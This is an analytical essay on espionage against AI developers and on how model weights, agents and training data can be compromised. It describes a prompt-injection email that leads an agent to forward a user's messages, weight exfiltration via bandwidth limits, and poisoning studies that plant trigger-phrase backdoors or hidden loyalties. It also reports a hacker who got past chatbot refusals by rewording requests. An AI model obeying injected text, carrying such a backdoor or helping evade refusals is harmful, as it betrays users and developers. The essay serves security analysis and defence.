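While still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports prosecutors' claim that an intern used Ding's identification card while Ding was in China, so that he seemed to be in the office.

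Ding's dealings with the Chinese state came later. In late 2023 he applied to a talent plan in Shanghai and wrote that he would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to assist two entities that the Chinese government controls. To prove economic espionage under US law, they had to show that he intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*, Judge Vince Chhabria told prosecutors that their evidence of Ding's intent came from September and October 2023, months after the copying had ended, and that they had never connected it to the copying. They pointed to Ding's download of the files to his own computer in December 2023, but this did not persuade Chhabria.

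Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August 2026. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that the trial gave no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". That describes someone who wanted to sell to the government rather than someone working as its agent.

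Even the original conviction in January did not prove that China sent Ding, although some people cited it as proof of a Chinese state operation. Ding had tried to have the case dismissed, arguing that no foreign government sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused because the statute does not require a foreign government's involvement, Courthouse News reports.

The theft convictions stand, although Ding is appealing. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he was sentenced on 1 September 2026 to 12 months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. Ding's lawyer had told the jury that his client never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus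 on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). A government can impose sanctions without meeting a criminal court's standard of proof, so these sanctions do not fill the gap Chhabria found in the evidence.

The ruling helped Ding, but it should reassure developers less, because Chinese law obliges companies and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. If Ding had built his supercomputer, officials could have demanded the designs, whatever he intended when he copied them. His case is evidence that one insider can take valuable secrets over many months, but not that an intelligence service has already done so.

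### Two incidents at OpenAI

In 2023 a hacker broke into a forum that OpenAI's employees used and gained access to internal secrets. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*, which relays a New York Times report, describes the hacker as a private individual. OpenAI told its employees but not the public. Some employees argued that if one person could get in, China could too. That is a fair inference about the company's defences in 2023, but it is little evidence of whether any state tried to break in.

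The recorder that OpenAI's security team found on 30 September 2026 looks more like spying. The thumb-sized device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room where executives met and briefed government officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026) reports that federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. According to the criminal complaint, he had asked an AI chatbot how to build a continuous recorder that responds to speech, connects to Wi-Fi and encrypts its memory card. OpenAI said it had used its own AI to identify the culprit and had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

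Prosecutors accuse Alfozan of illegally using a device to intercept conversations, a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, as his lawyer pointed out. The lawyer also called the allegations "wholly out of character" and denied any foreign plot. The director of national intelligence nevertheless responded to the case by promising to protect American intellectual property from foreign threats.

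Alfozan's nationality and the choice of room are reasons to investigate a Saudi connection, but neither shows that one exists. An employee might record executives for money, for a rival, for a journalist or out of a personal grievance. If the allegations are true, an insider got a working microphone into one of the company's most sensitive rooms. The security team then found it, though it is unclear from the published account how long it had been there.

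### Palantir and Nvidia

The November 2026 indictment of Igor D'iu comes closest to a state operation, although the target, Palantir, makes data and defence software, not frontier models. Court papers do not name the company, but a person familiar with the investigation identified it to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*.

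CBS News' *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm* sets out the allegations. D'iu's handlers recruited him through Telegram, told him he was working for "the Motherland", and gave him money and equipment. He crossed the border from Mexico in July and watched employees at a coffee shop near the Palo Alto office, where he photographed their laptop screens. His handlers told him to leave his computer in particular places near the company so they could operate it remotely and try to collect information from employees nearby. On 3 September he followed a woman's car for almost 30 miles, until the emergency operator she had called directed her to a police station. FBI agents later found about $18,000 in cash, a forged American passport and a notebook with ten employees' addresses.

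Two of the four counts accuse D'iu of acting as a Russian agent, and the chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco referred to a "state-sponsored operation". In the published charges, prosecutors do not name the service involved, and D'iu has not been tried. A source close to the company's thinking said the attempted breach failed. Prosecutors say the motive was Palantir's help to Ukraine, not copying AI.

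The methods would work just as well outside an AI developer's office. D'iu allegedly did not need to enter the building, because employees took their screens to the coffee shop.

*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after affair with alleged Chinese spy* (Myers and Moran, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, who is no relation. According to the article, US intelligence officials suspect that China's MSS recruited her to get close to him. Nvidia supplies most of the chips used to train frontier models, and she had run Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. She was allegedly tasked with gathering intelligence on him and on American AI chips, and with encouraging Nvidia to make its most advanced chips available to China.

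The evidence for that is disputed. On the day of the resignation, the US attorney general said his department had not concluded whether she was a spy. CNN's sources said officials disagreed about how strong the evidence of recruitment was, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang*. Beijing denies the allegation. Chakraborty's *Jensen Huang-Alice Huang affair* adds that Singapore investigated her over possible false declarations in server purchases, but not over espionage, and that nobody had been charged. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets, but it said so when it announced its inquiry, before the inquiry could have found any evidence.

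If the suspicion is right, the aim was to influence Nvidia's decisions about which chips to sell and to whom. That could do more for Chinese AI than stealing many documents would. No AI developer's security team could have prevented it, because the executive worked for a supplier.

### Applicants under false names

Before it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

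Companies have a legal reason to mention every possible risk in such a filing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that long lists of risks are normal. The warning about pressure on staff is therefore weak evidence that anyone has been pressured. The statement about applicants deserves more weight, because it describes past events and a company can face lawsuits for misleading its investors.

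The published passages contain no country name, no count of the applicants, and no information on whether Anthropic hired any of them. North Korean IT workers are the obvious suspects, but ordinary fraudsters also apply for well-paid remote jobs under false names. A more careful intelligence service might send someone with a real name and degree.

### What the absence of a confirmed theft shows

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. Some people take this as a sign that the developers' defences work, and others that the thieves are too good to be caught. A short calculation shows how strongly the lack of confirmed cases supports either conclusion.

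Let *q* be the chance that a successful theft would have become public by now. Then, by Bayes' rule,

odds of a theft, given silence = odds before considering the silence × (1 − *q*)

Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The lack of any public report of a theft should lower that estimate to about 17% if four in five such thefts would have come to light, but only to about 47% if one in ten would have.

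The lack of public reports can't raise the estimate that states have already succeeded, so anyone who believes they have needs other grounds, such as weak defences or the value of what they could steal. Those who believe states have not succeeded need a high *q*, meaning that a theft would probably have become public, and the evidence for that is poor. The experts whom RAND interviewed said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI came out only through the press. A thief who copies weights also leaves the originals in place. When someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, everybody knew because the files were on the internet, but an intelligence service would keep stolen weights to itself.

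A theft could still become apparent from how the thief uses the weights. If China had passed stolen weights to its companies, their models might have caught up suddenly with American ones. The Cipher Brief reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, claimed that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic. But distillation and good research could produce the same result, and AISI's tests of other Chinese models found that they still trailed the American leaders. That lag is mild evidence against a theft for commercial use, but it has almost no bearing on whether an intelligence service is secretly running a stolen model to find zero-days.

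The people caught so far are also a poor sample of those who might be spying, because careful operations are less likely to end in court. Ding copied files to an account in his own name. D'iu, if the indictment is accurate, ran a red light while following an employee who had noticed him. The known cases are therefore little help in estimating how many others there are. Randy Watt, a security consultant whose firm sells threat assessments, told the Wall Street Journal that "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but he gave no basis for the number.

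Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, is 90% certain that spies have already infiltrated the big AI labs, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*. That is an opinion, though not an absurd one. If one employee in a thousand were working for a foreign service, and each case were independent, the chance of at least one spy among 2,300 employees would be

1 − 0.999²³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

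The leading companies together employ far more people than that. But the rate of one in a thousand is invented, and Coxon's figure can be no more reliable than the rate he had in mind. A spy employed at one of these companies might still be unable to copy the weights, since most employees should have no access to them.

Disclosure may improve after Anthropic's listing, because American securities rules require a listed company to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The attorney general can delay a report for reasons of national security. If Anthropic reports nothing after it lists, that should be slightly stronger evidence than before that it has found no material incident, though it could still have missed a theft.

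In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna of California sent letters asking for data, which would be more useful than further opinions. The most informative figures would be how many intrusions and insider cases each developer has found, how many of those the developer or the government attributes to a state, and how long each went unnoticed. If developers typically found these cases within a few days, *q* would be higher than the pessimists assume. If detection typically took a year, the lack of a confirmed theft would be very weak evidence that none had happened in the past year.

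## Whether frontier AI is harder to secure than a mobile phone

Outsiders know far more about break-ins to phones than to AI developers. Researchers can examine an infected phone, phone makers publish the flaws they fix, and brokers advertise what they will pay for new ones. The premise that frontier AI is harder to secure than a phone relies on this record. Aschenbrenner puts hacking iPhones first in his list of what states can do.

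### What Pegasus does to a phone

Pegasus, NSO Group's spyware, gives its operator access to a phone's notes, pictures, encrypted messages, microphone and camera. Encryption in the messaging app doesn't protect the messages, because Pegasus reads them on the phone, where they are decrypted.

The attacks have continued. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* (2026) describes a member of Serbia's student protest movement whose phone was infected with Pegasus in December 2025 and January 2026. The spyware arrived through iMessage in a zero-click attack that the owner could not have seen. After Apple warned the activist, the Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group that studies spyware, examined the phone. The lab believes Apple had fixed the flaw used in the attack in April 2025. If so, the phone's software was at least seven months out of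 date, and the attackers did not need a zero-day.

The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) names a more senior victim, Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade. It also reports that at least 14 people in Serbia were targeted with advanced spyware in 2026, including protesters, activists and opposition politicians. Whoever ordered these attacks thought student protest justified the cost of the spyware.

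### What an attack costs

Breaking into a phone usually takes a series of exploits (working methods of using a flaw), called an exploit chain. The first gets the attacker's code running in the browser or a messaging app. Others let that code escape the app's confined space and take control of the core of the operating system.

Brokers buy such chains from the researchers who build them. Security Affairs reports that one broker, Crowdfense, offered $3 million in 2019 for a zero-click attack on an iPhone or Android phone. By 2024 its top payout was $9 million. Inflation explains little of that rise. Better defences probably explain most of it, although a growing number of buyers would also push the price up. Crowdfense advertises these prices to attract sellers, so it may have paid less in actual sales.

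$9 million spread over 300 phones is $30,000 per attack. Few criminals would pay that to read a stranger's messages, but a government might well pay it to follow a dissident.

Phone makers also buy exploits, so that they can fix the flaws. In November 2025 Apple doubled its top award for a zero-click exploit chain to $2 million, and bonuses can raise it above $5 million. According to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*, Google now offers that sum for a zero-click attack that takes over a Pixel phone's security chip and persists on the phone. A researcher who cares only about money might still earn more by selling to a broker.

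### What Apple and Google have changed

Lockdown Mode blocks or restricts features that attackers often use. It makes the phone less convenient, so it suits people who have reason to think someone is targeting them.

Apple's memory protection works without the owner having to turn it on. Most advanced phone attacks depend on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a defence built into the iPhone 17. The phone gives each piece of memory a secret tag, and the chip lets a program use that piece only if the request carries the same tag. Neighbouring pieces have different tags, so a program that runs past the end of one piece will not have the right tag for the next. The phone also changes the tag when it reuses a piece of memory, so old references to it no longer work. When the tags don't match, the phone shuts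 the program down and logs the event.

Apple worked on this memory protection for about five years, while its own team of attackers tried to defeat it. The team tried to rebuild real spyware chains by swapping in new flaws, but could not get any of them to work. The result is impressive, but it comes from the company that sells the phones. Apple also concedes that "there's no such thing as perfect security", and the tags miss a few rare kinds of memory error. Older iPhones get only the protections that work without the new chip.

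Google offered memory tagging before Apple did, through an opt-in Android programme for people at high risk. Apple, which competes with Google, says Google's version is less effective because the operating system does not support it as deeply.

### Second-hand spyware

Apple's 2025 description of attacks on the iPhone was out of date within months. When it announced its memory protection, the company said that no widespread malware attack on the phone had ever succeeded, and that the only attacks it saw on the system itself came from mercenary spyware aimed at a very small number of people.

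Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, forming five complete chains, through three groups of users. In February 2025, a customer of a surveillance company was using part of the kit. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake websites, mostly about finance, where it attacked visitors' vulnerable iPhones and searched them for cryptocurrency wallets. Google does not know how the kit changed hands but suspects a market in second-hand exploits.

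An up-to-date iPhone was safe from Coruna, an exploit kit that works only on versions of iOS released up to December 2023. The kit also quits if Lockdown Mode is on, perhaps because its exploits fail in that mode or because its makers did not want a cautious owner to discover the exploits.

DarkSword, another kit, worked against newer software. It uses six flaws. Help Net Security's *DarkSword* (2026) dates Apple's first repair of them to July 2025, four months before the earliest known attack, and the last to February 2026, three months after that attack. The targets were in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), the kit's users included several surveillance companies and suspected state groups.

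AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) says that by November 2026, criminals accounted for most of one security report's detections of government-grade iPhone spyware. Criminals infect more phones and probably take less care to hide, so they are likely to be overrepresented among detections. Even so, criminals can now use tools that once cost a government millions.

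Strong defence has therefore made phones harder to attack, but it hasn't ended the attacks. How much it helps depends on the owner. Someone who has a recent phone, installs updates at once and uses Lockdown Mode is a hard target, while old exploits can work for years on other people's phones. It is too early to say how well Apple's memory protection will hold. Neither Coruna nor the Serbian student's infection tested it, because both used flaws that Apple had apparently fixed before the iPhone 17 went on sale.

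### Eight points of comparison

The table compares one person's phone with a whole frontier AI developer. Any such comparison between a device and an organisation is rough. The last column is a judgement about which is easier to defend on each point.

| Point | One person's phone | A frontier developer | Easier to defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | One device | Thousands of laptops, phones, accounts and servers | Phone |
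| Exposure to strangers | Anyone with the number can send it data | Anyone can write to staff, but weight servers can be shielded | Depends on the asset |
| Control of the hardware | The owner, or whoever seizes the phone | The developer or its cloud provider | Developer |
| Size and age of the code | Large and partly old, mostly from one maker | Large and fast-changing, from many makers | Phone |
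| People with access | Usually one | Hundreds or thousands | Phone |
| Supply chain | Long, with one maker in charge | Long, with nobody in charge of all of it | Phone |
| Speed of repair | The owner has to install each update | Staff can repair their own servers at once | Developer |
| Noticing a breach | The owner sees nothing | Staff can log and study activity | Developer |

An attacker can start with a developer's weakest device, and some of its devices are phones. An employee's phone holds work chats, and its microphone can pick up what is said in meetings. An intelligence service with Pegasus might learn algorithmic insights this way without breaking into the company's network. A developer can't keep those insights much safer than the phones of the people who know them. This limit doesn't apply to the model weights, because no phone needs to store or access them.

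Phones are easier to attack in one way, because an attacker can buy an iPhone and test an exploit on it in private until it works before using it on a target. The attacker can't buy a copy of an AI developer's internal network and has to explore the real one, where each mistake might raise an alarm.

A phone processes messages from strangers before its owner has looked at them, which makes zero-click attacks possible. An AI developer's staff also receive emails, job applications and shared documents from people they don't know. The servers that hold the model weights need much less outside contact, because the company can limit them to requests that its other systems have already checked.

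Frontier AI is easier to protect physically than a phone, which police or thieves can take from its owner. In Serbia, someone used Cellebrite's forensic tools to plant the spyware NoviSpy on activists' devices. A data centre has guards, although they often work for a cloud company that rents space to the developer. But phone makers have more influence over hardware design. Apple designed its chip and operating system together, while most AI developers buy chips that another company designed. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, lists two kinds of hardware protection for model weights among its top ten priorities. This suggests that today's hardware does not protect weights well enough.

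In February 2026 Apple fixed a security flaw that had been in iOS for about ten years, according to Slashdot's *Apple Patches Decade-Old IOS Zero-Day, Possibly Exploited By Commercial Spyware*. An AI developer's own code is newer, but it runs on operating systems and open-source libraries that can be just as old and can hide similar flaws.

The age of the code probably matters less than how attackers get in. Attackers spend millions on phone exploits because cheaper methods often fail, but a stolen password may be enough to get into a company. RAND gave even criminal gangs its top score for deceiving staff.

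An AI developer has to trust many people who might steal from it, as Google found with Ding, while a phone's owner has no reason to steal from their own phone. A developer also has to trust more suppliers. Apple reviews the apps in its store, while a developer takes in software libraries, cloud services and training data from large parts of the internet. Training data creates a risk that has no close equivalent on phones. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that a malicious source of training data can give a model degraded or dangerous capabilities.

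AI developers can get security fixes installed faster than Apple can. A developer can patch its own servers on the day a fix appears, while Apple depends on the owners of more than 2.35 billion active devices to install its updates. In January 2024 Apple fixed one of the main flaws that Coruna exploits, but criminals were still using it almost two years later. Theft is harder for a developer to recover from, because it can't take back stolen weights, whereas a phone's owner can change the passwords and buy a new phone.

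The Serbian student learned of the attack only because Apple looks for signs of such attacks. A developer can record every login and large transfer and pay people to study the records. This gives it an advantage over a phone's owner, but a limited one, because a large company produces a lot of ordinary activity for an intruder to hide in. The SolarWinds intruders, for example, stayed hidden for more than a year.

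The phone scores one point higher than the developer in the table, but the distribution of points matters more than the total. The phone does better where the developer's size, staff and suppliers are the problem, while the developer does better on hardware, repair and monitoring, which protect the servers that store the weights.

### A secret model and a model that resists manipulation

"Securing AI" can mean keeping the weights secret, which is ordinary computer security at a small number of sites. It can also mean building a model that outsiders can't manipulate through the material it reads, which nobody knows how to do completely.

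The main form of this manipulation is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. It matters most for AI agents, which are models with tools that let them act. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their new emails, and one email, from a stranger, contains an instruction to send the user's other messages to an outside address. The program around the model fetches the emails and passes their text to it. The model receives both the user's request and the stranger's instruction as text, and it may act on both.

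In ordinary software, programmers can usually keep commands apart from data. Many flaws are places where they failed to, which they can repair once they find them. Apple's memory tags go further, because the chip enforces a fixed rule about which memory a program may use. Nobody has found a comparable rule for language. A sentence in an email may be an instruction the agent's owner wants it to follow, an attack, or a quoted attack the owner is asking about.

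Developers train their models to ignore malicious instructions, but training does not guarantee that they will. Rescorla explains that a model can fail on an input very similar to those it handled correctly in training, and may respond differently to the same input given twice. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for a model than for ordinary software. He concludes that it is "not known how to completely secure agentic AI systems", and says current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails should not be able to send files out of the company without a person's approval.

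Training and filters are still worth having. A filter that catches 99 malicious inputs in 100 would stop most casual attackers. It would do much less against an intelligence service that can write thousands of variants and needs only one to get through.

Prompt injection does not by itself expose the weights, because a chatbot can't access the file unless someone gives it a tool that can read it. The risk is greater when a developer's engineers use agents in their work. Some agents can run any command on the engineer's computer, so a malicious sentence in a web page or a library's documentation could cause an agent to act inside the company. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked permission rules for agents third in importance, one place above using special hardware to protect weights and code while a model runs.

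Phones are also vulnerable to prompt injection if they run an agent that reads messages and acts on them. So although prompt injection is a good reason to think that AI agents are harder to secure than older software, it gives little reason to think that a developer's servers are harder to secure than a phone.

### How long the weights take to leave

Because a frontier model is so large, a developer can make it slow to steal by keeping the weights on servers with few outside connections and limiting how much data those connections carry. This defence would not work for a phone, because a phone has to exchange data freely to be useful and the data a spy wants from it is small. If a year of someone's text messages came to 10 megabytes, a spy could copy them in 80 seconds at 1 megabit per second.

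Suppose that a model has one trillion parameters, which are the numbers that make up its weights, and stores each in two bytes. The file is 2 terabytes (TB), or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The time needed to send it is

time in seconds = size in bits ÷ bits per second

| Outgoing limit | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|
| 1,000 Mbit/s (1 Gbit/s) | 4.4 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days |
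| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days |

At the highest rate the theft could be over before the next morning. At the lowest it would take half a year, and the defenders would have many more chances to notice it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple model of this. If defenders have a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft on any given day, a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability

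(1 − *p*)ᵀ

With a 1% daily chance of detection, the thief would succeed about 98% of the time at 100 Mbit/s but only about 16% of the time at 1 Mbit/s. If nobody is watching, a bandwidth limit only delays the theft. Brown and colleagues also find that compressing the weights could shorten a theft from months to days, so a limit that looks safe for the full file may be too high.

The developer can lower the limit on outgoing data only so far, because customers' answers must fit within it. Suppose ten million people a day each receive ten pages of text, at 3 kilobytes a page. Those answers total 300 gigabytes a day, or an average of about 28 Mbit/s. If the limit allows an extra tenth for busy periods, that spare capacity could carry a 2 TB model out in about 67 days. If each person also receives one 1-megabyte picture, an extra tenth could carry the model out in about two days.

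These customer numbers are invented, but they show that a text service can have a much tighter limit than one that produces pictures or video. The developer can also check that outgoing data looks like a normal answer, which makes the spare capacity harder for an attacker to use. Serving customers from more sites would lower the limit each site needs, but the developer would have another copy of the weights to protect at every additional site.

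Limits on outgoing data protect only large files. The roughly two thousand pages that Ding took would come to about 6 megabytes as plain text, at 3 kilobytes a page, and could leave in 48 seconds at 1 Mbit/s. The limits do nothing against sabotage or covert use, and they don't stop an insider who can reach the right machine from carrying out 2 TB on a pocket-sized drive. They also fail if researchers keep another copy of the weights on a server without a limit.

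Apple's experience is some evidence that servers can be safer than phones. The company offers $1 million to anyone who demonstrates broad unauthorised access to iCloud, the service that stores its customers' data. When it announced the award, Apple said that nobody had yet demonstrated such an attack. Like an AI service, iCloud has to handle requests from a huge number of strangers. But this evidence is only modest, because an intelligence service with such access would hardly report it to collect a bounty.

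### Which reading of the premise holds

If "frontier AI" means a whole company, it is harder to secure than a mobile phone. An intelligence service that can break into phones can break into those of the developer's staff, and it can also target the developer's suppliers, passwords and employees. AI agents that have to read hostile material are also harder to secure than a phone, because no known method makes them reliably safe. This matters for theft mainly when an agent has access to the developer's own systems.

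Model weights alone are probably not harder to secure than a mobile phone. A developer that keeps few copies, limits which people and programs can reach them, and restricts outgoing data can give the weights protections that no phone owner has. Keeping them in an isolated data centre would protect them even more. These measures slow research and make the service less convenient to run, so developers may not adopt them. A developer that leaves copies of its weights on ordinary research servers loses most of its advantage over a phone owner.

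Even so, a state could be more likely to steal a leading model's weights than to break into a phone, since few targets would better justify an OC5 operation. Gekker and colleagues write that threats from states exceed what any single company can address. Some of them disclose that they work for a firm that sells security services to AI developers, but the claim is worth taking seriously because a state would spend more to get the weights than to get into a phone.

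## What a state would gain from a compromised AI developer

An intruder at an AI developer could steal the weights or the training methods, sabotage a model, or read what users have typed into it. Whether the breach would do more damage than a hacked phone depends on which of these the intruder does.

### A finished model at a fraction of the cost

Developers spend heavily on a model before anyone can use it. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that GPT-4 had cost an estimated $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, excluding most of the cost of talent and infrastructure. Costs were already rising fast. Using a finished model is much cheaper, at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) by Nevo's figure. At that rate, $78 million would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 20 billion pages of text.

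A state that stole a model would still need chips to run it. A 2-terabyte model would fill the memory of 20 chips with 100 gigabytes each, and running it takes some additional memory. A state with a leading intelligence service can get a few dozen chips despite export controls. The controls matter more if it wants to run many copies of the model. A few copies might be enough to search for zero-days, but a chatbot for a whole country would need large data centres.

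Running the stolen model also takes know-how. Nevo says the thief may need details of the architecture (how the model's parts fit together), which the weights don't always reveal. He considers such needs minor compared with training a model from scratch. That is probably right for China, whose companies already run their own large models, but less so for a state that has never run one.

The developer's safeguards would not stop a thief for long. The developer can't ban suspicious accounts or monitor how people use the model on somebody else's servers. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the stolen weights, like everything else it has learned, so more training can undo it, as Ladish's group showed with Llama 2. A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. The thief would then have to teach the model that material, which is probably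 harder than removing refusals.

### How soon a stolen model goes out of date

The usual objection is that a better model will replace the stolen one within months. Nevo partly accepts this for economic competition between states, but he thinks a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

The estimate of "years" now looks too high, at least for China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, which is close to AISI's figure for hacking tasks. Several of the best open models are Chinese. RAND assumes a budget of up to $1 billion for an OC5 operation, which is a lot to spend on a model only a few months ahead of those available for free.

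*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) takes the objection further. The Chinese open model Kimi 2.5 came out in late January 2026, about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.2. An independent evaluation found it competitive with both on structured security tasks, though not as good at discovering and exploiting flaws. Uren also describes a careless young man in Addis Ababa who used the two American models to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Uren believes that an open model on the man's own computer could now do the same work. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on defence.

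This argument is strong for ordinary hacking but weaker for a capable state, which already has people who can break into poorly defended companies. Such a state would gain more from a model that finds new flaws, and Kimi was behind at finding them.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, gives a state another reason not to steal a model, but it only works if the state can query the original. Customers can't query an unreleased model, and a released one may refuse the requests that would reveal its most dangerous skills.

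All three objections are weakest when a developer is withholding a capability. Suppose it finishes a model that is unusually good at finding zero-days, then delays the release for two months while software makers patch their products. If open models catch up four months after the release, someone who stole the weights the day the model was finished would have had six months with them. Open models could take longer to catch up after a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

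Six months with a stolen model may be enough, because the effects of using it can last longer. A zero-day found with the model works until someone fixes it, and the thief keeps any documents stolen through it even after that. Nevo similarly argues that if a model can help someone do something terrible, it is little comfort that the developer has a better one a few months later.

A stolen model that can do AI research might not go out of date, because the thief could use it to build its successor. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of such a model just as AI begins to improve itself rapidly. He thinks China could then start automating its own research at once, even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would vanish. He gives too little weight to chips. Automated research would need many copies of the model and computing power for their experiments,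 so a state short of chips would advance more slowly than the victim, though still much faster than it could have without the theft.

### Methods that improve every later model

A stolen training method can improve each model the thief builds from then on. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of

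10^0.5 ≈ 3.2

If the thief is *n* years behind in methods, stealing the newer ones has the same effect as multiplying its computing power by 10^(0.5*n*), so two years of methods would be equivalent to having ten times as many chips. Aschenbrenner guessed that US export controls had made computing about three times as expensive for Chinese labs. On his figures, about one year of leaked methods would offset that.

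He also expected developers to run short of internet text to train on, so that more computing power alone would no longer produce better models. A lab without new methods for getting around this shortage would be stuck, however many chips it had. One possible method he named was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. DeepSeek published its own reinforcement learning method for training models to reason in January 2025, seven months after his essay, and nobody has shown that it stole the idea.

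Methods also go out of date, but differently from weights. They lose their value as secrets once rivals work them out or someone publishes them, and a thief saves only the time it would have needed to find them itself. That may be months for a well-staffed Chinese lab, and could be many years for a state with few AI researchers, although such a state might not have the chips to use the methods. The thief also learns what the developer tried without success, which the developer is unlikely to publish.

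### A fault that waits for a signal

The SolarWinds hackers corrupted the system that assembled the company's software from its source code, so programmers who checked the source code saw only what they had written. Training a model creates a similar problem, because a developer can read the training data but cannot reliably find a planted behaviour by reading the model's weights.

The planted behaviour might be a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears in its input. A more ambitious fault would be a hidden loyalty, such as a coding assistant writing slightly weaker code whenever it works for a certain country's defence ministry. A fault in a popular model could reach as many organisations as the SolarWinds update did. No state is publicly known to have done this to a frontier developer.

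*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by AISI, Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, measured how much bad data an attacker needs to plant a simple backdoor in a model. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models harder to poison. The study tested whether the number of documents matters instead.

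The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. This was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. For the two smaller sizes, they also tested half and double the amount of clean data. They ran each set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

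At every size, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor, while 100 were not. In the largest model's data, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. If the attacker had really needed 0.1%, the number of documents of that length would have been

0.001 × 260 billion tokens ÷ 1,680 tokens per document ≈ 155,000

A person could write 250 documents by hand.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a more dangerous backdoor. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a finished model from Meta, further to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The model behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests could easily miss the backdoor.

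These results fall well short of showing that someone could sabotage a frontier model. A model with a trillion parameters would be 77 times as large as the biggest one trained in the study. The study did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and earlier research on this is inconclusive. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on clean data. A hidden loyalty is also far more complicated than producing gibberish, so it may take more poisoned documents to instil.

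An attacker can put poisoned documents on the web without breaching anyone, but an intelligence service inside the developer would have better options. It could add poisoned examples near the end of training, when little clean data remains to weaken them, and then read the developer's test results to see whether the fault had survived. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has one advantage, because the attacker must choose the poison first and the developer can then search both the data and the finished model.

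### What users type

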